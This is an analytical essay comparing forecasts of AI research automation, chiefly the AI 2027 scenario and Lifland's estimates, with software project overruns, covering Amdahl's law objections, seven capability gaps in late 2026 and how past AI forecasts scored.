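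Newman's main objection was also about work that AI can't accelerate. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that stays slow limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI gives no help with activities that make up 1% of AI research, the research can go at most 100 times as fast, far short of the 2,000-fold speedup that *AI 2027* assumed at the end. Greenblatt replied that a superhuman AI researcher, by definition, does every part of the job at least as well as the best human and 30 times as fast. Even the slowest 1% would then go 30 times as fast, which raises the limit to 3,000. Greenblatt saw computing power for experiments as the serious limit. Greenblatt also thought the forecast's speedups were too high and its estimates of the time humans alone would need were somewhat too long, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

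In a follow-up post, Newman withdrew the objection based on Amdahl's law. Newman had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that does what people with that job title do, whereas the forecasters meant one that does everything involved in producing better models. But the broader definition makes each milestone harder to reach. Newman now thought that even a superhuman coder would have to be close to an AGI and that companies would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help, so the possible delay now came before that milestone rather than after it.

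Newman also accepted that the recent history of AI forecasts counts against Hofstadter's law, and might even justify applying it in reverse. Lifland gave the law little weight for this reason. Three years earlier Lifland had expected AGI around 2060, but the median was now around 2031, so adding time for unexpected delays would have made the old forecast even less accurate. Newman suggested that rapid progress may also reveal how much remains to be done, so that AI moves faster towards a goal that turns out to be farther away. Newman acknowledged offering no evidence for this beyond the gap between benchmark scores and practical use.

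### Six differences from a project

A software team is finished when its product does what the client asked for, and every change to the specification adds work. The automated coder milestone is defined by a result rather than a specification. It is reached when a company prefers AI to its engineers, whatever the AI's design. This tends to make the date earlier, because a company that gets stuck can try another approach. But a loose definition can also make necessary work easy to overlook, as Newman found with the superhuman AI researcher, and this makes the date later.

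Competition also makes AI milestones arrive earlier. Overrun surveys follow single projects, but several companies are working towards the same AI milestones, and the first to succeed sets the date. Suppose four companies each have a median wait of 27 months, with the same spread as the developer's three tasks. If their delays are independent, the median wait for the first success is 16 months. In practice the gain is smaller, because the companies use similar methods and chips and the same obstacle often delays them all. Competition also matters less if one company is well ahead. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic falls from about 2x to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Forecasts that extend record scores already include the effect of competition, since a record is the best result from any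 company.

Most project teams stay about the same size, while the computing power and staff devoted to AI have grown every year. Growth shortens the delay caused by underestimating the work. Suppose a job planned for three years turns out to need twice the expected work. A team of constant size would take six years, while a team that doubles its output every year would take 3.9, an overrun of 30% instead of 100%. Any forecast based on past trends already assumes some growth, so only a change in the growth rate should change the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power for training and human labour to grow more slowly in later years. But Halstead said in August 2026 that the AI Futures Project hadn't updated its data on inputs since December, and that investment looked likely to be higher than it had seemed in December.

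In a software project, finishing the database does not advance work on the user screens, but a better training method might close several AI gaps at once. Lifland argued that coding tasks that take a person months rarely have intermediate results that a program can check, so an AI has to learn them in much the same way as vaguer tasks. Lifland therefore expected coding to be automated not much earlier than other, fuzzier skills. If Lifland is right, adding up the time needed to close each gap gives too late a date. But the same argument implies that long coding tasks are harder to learn than success on short ones suggests, and that a method that fails could leave several gaps open together.

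Some of the listed advances may turn out to be unnecessary, which again makes the date earlier. Newman wondered whether an AI researcher would have to write superhuman fiction to improve the fiction of later models. Greenblatt thought not, because human researchers don't have to and the internet already holds a vast amount of writing to learn from. Similarly, the definition of the automated coder doesn't require 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast, so a forecaster could shorten or drop the cost-and-speed gap, which had a median of 6.9 months in Lifland's list.

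The largest difference is that AI speeds up the work of building AI. A software team's tools seldom become several times better halfway through a project. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, under every economic model he tried. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

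A self-reinforcing speedup can bring a date forward by years. Cotra notes that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. But AI may not be the whole cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks more computing power for *experiments* is a likely driver. If so, part of the acceleration comes from growing inputs rather than better tools, and that part will last only as long as the supply of chips keeps up.

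### The seven gaps in late 2026

If several gaps were closing together, recent evaluations should show progress on most items on the April 2025 list. Neither METR nor Epoch AI organises its tests by that list, so matching their results to it takes some judgment.

| Gap | Late 2026 | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | Partly crossed | An extrapolated 27 hours at 80% success, against about 90 required |
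| Engineering complexity | Perhaps partly crossed | Much more merged code at Anthropic, but this is indirect evidence |
| Feedback loops | Open | Weak results where success depends on judgment |
| Parallel projects | Unclear | METR's tasks were self-contained at the start of the year |
| Specialisation | Partly crossed | Useful work inside AI companies, with many failures |
| Cost and speed | Open | Agents are several times as fast as people, not 30 times |
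| Other gaps | Unclear | Nobody can check off work that nobody has named |

The time-horizon gap is the easiest to judge because it is expressed as a number. The 27 hours is Naam's extrapolated figure for the start of September. Going from 27 to 90 hours takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months at the pace METR reported in November, so the gap would close around March 2027. But Lifland and Jurkovic allowed anything from 8 to 1,000 hours. AI has already passed 8 hours and, at that pace, would not reach 1,000 until spring 2028. If the 12-minute horizon inside OpenAI is the better guide to real projects, the gap is still almost nine doublings.

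There is less evidence about projects that span several codebases. In January METR (2026) noted that all of its tasks were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. It therefore warned against assuming that an AI with a three-year horizon could take over a person's three-year project. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, but a longer task doesn't necessarily involve more collaboration.

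The evidence on specialisation is mixed. OpenAI's agents succeed at most checks on training runs but fail at most of the complex coding needed to run finished models. Epoch AI's own work is a harder test of specialisation, and no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

AI progress differs most clearly from a software project in its feedback loops. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, although designing such tests is an ordinary part of AI research. The usual explanation, given by Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

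An AI can acquire some judgment when answers can be checked. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests how well AI systems choose experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. The obstacle may therefore be a lack of feedback during training rather than the nature of judgment itself. If so, a company could make progress by finding ways to check vaguer work, but that might require experts or months of waiting.

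So far the results fit FutureSearch's median of 18 months for this gap better than Lifland's six. The dispute isn't settled, because Lifland's six months start only once AI has crossed the time-horizon gap. If models reach that point in 2027 and still can't design a useful evaluation by the end of the year, Lifland's median will have been too short.

Even a solution inside AI research might not work in other fields. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings at Anthropic concern the automation of AI research and provide no evidence about the next step, which is building an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. That step could depend on collecting data outside AI companies, which faster programming would not speed up much.

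### How *AI 2027* has scored

The scenario offers a more direct comparison with software overruns, because it attached dates to many measurable predictions. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues found that progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. The qualitative predictions had more mixed results. Lifland and colleagues thought the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The next section predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and rush to acquire computing power, which apparently had not happened. It also predicted that the leading American company would have better security against AI agents than they thought Anthropic or OpenAI had.

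Progress at 75% of the expected pace makes everything take a third longer. That is within the 30% to 40% average overrun in the software surveys, but those surveys measured cost or effort, not time. The schedule overrun in Jenkins's survey was 22%. If the inputs to AI research double every year, a stage that should take 12 months but takes 16 uses about 52% more work than planned, which is more than the 30% to 40% in the surveys.

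The range of 70% to 90%, which corresponds to overruns of 43% to 11%, is also wide enough to fit many outcomes. The first grading, in February, depended just as much on the method. Its main aggregates ranged from 58% to 66%, but averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures and explained why. But the people who wrote the scenario also chose the measures, and by August they had removed some older predictions and lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. They disclosed these choices, but an independent grader might have made others.

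A single scenario would be weak evidence even if it were graded perfectly. Suppose someone is undecided between two hypotheses, that AI forecasts typically overrun by a third and that they are typically on time. If forecasts vary as much under both hypotheses as the developer's tasks did, one overrun of exactly a third should move that person from 50% to about 53% in favour of the first.

The most important predictions in *AI 2027* aren't due yet. *AI 2027* forecasts a superhuman coder in March 2027, with further milestones after that. Its team has so far graded mostly early, measurable predictions, but there is no good measure of the work that AI does worst. Software projects can look nearly finished for a long time, and a pace measured before the parts are integrated may not last.

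The same progress can also count as an overrun or an early finish, depending on which forecast is treated as the plan. Lifland gave about a 20% chance that progress would be at least as fast as in the scenario, so the scenario was never a median forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, counting from April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive in about November 2027 instead of March. That is eight months later than in the scenario, but more than a year earlier than Lifland's model predicted at the time and more than two years earlier than Lifland's published median.

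By November, the acceleration due to AI appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario, according to a calculation by Lifland and colleagues that assumes METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. In August, AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures furthest behind. The new result rests on a single company and a very uncertain estimate. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues converted a 2x acceleration, four-fifths of it due to AI, into an AI speedup of 1.7x. The same kind of conversion turns the 1.4x estimate that includes other companies' models into a speedup of about 1.3x, which could eliminate the five-month lead.

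### Forecasts that were too slow

Other forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low. Todd's own March 2025 estimates of what AI could do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued were also too low.

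The leaders of AI companies were the main exception. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, an overrun of 0 to 200%, so in their case AI progress does resemble a software project. Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate how long their own work will take while observers overestimate it, and Todd's results follow the same pattern. Company leaders also have investors to impress, so the planning fallacy may explain only part of their error.

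Todd's comparison is also limited because it covers a short period of unusually fast progress and can't include milestones that nobody has reached. The forecasts that proved too slow were largely about benchmarks and other measurable results, where AI has done best, so their errors don't rule out a long delay on work without clear feedback.

Adding a standard software overrun to every AI forecast is risky. A company's announced date for its own system probably needs one, but an outsider's forecast of measured ability may need to be moved earlier, as Cotra's January forecast did. The predicted date for a 24-hour time horizon was the end of 2026. Adding a third to the wait would have moved it to April 2027, but at the pace METR later reported, AI would have reached that horizon by June 2026.
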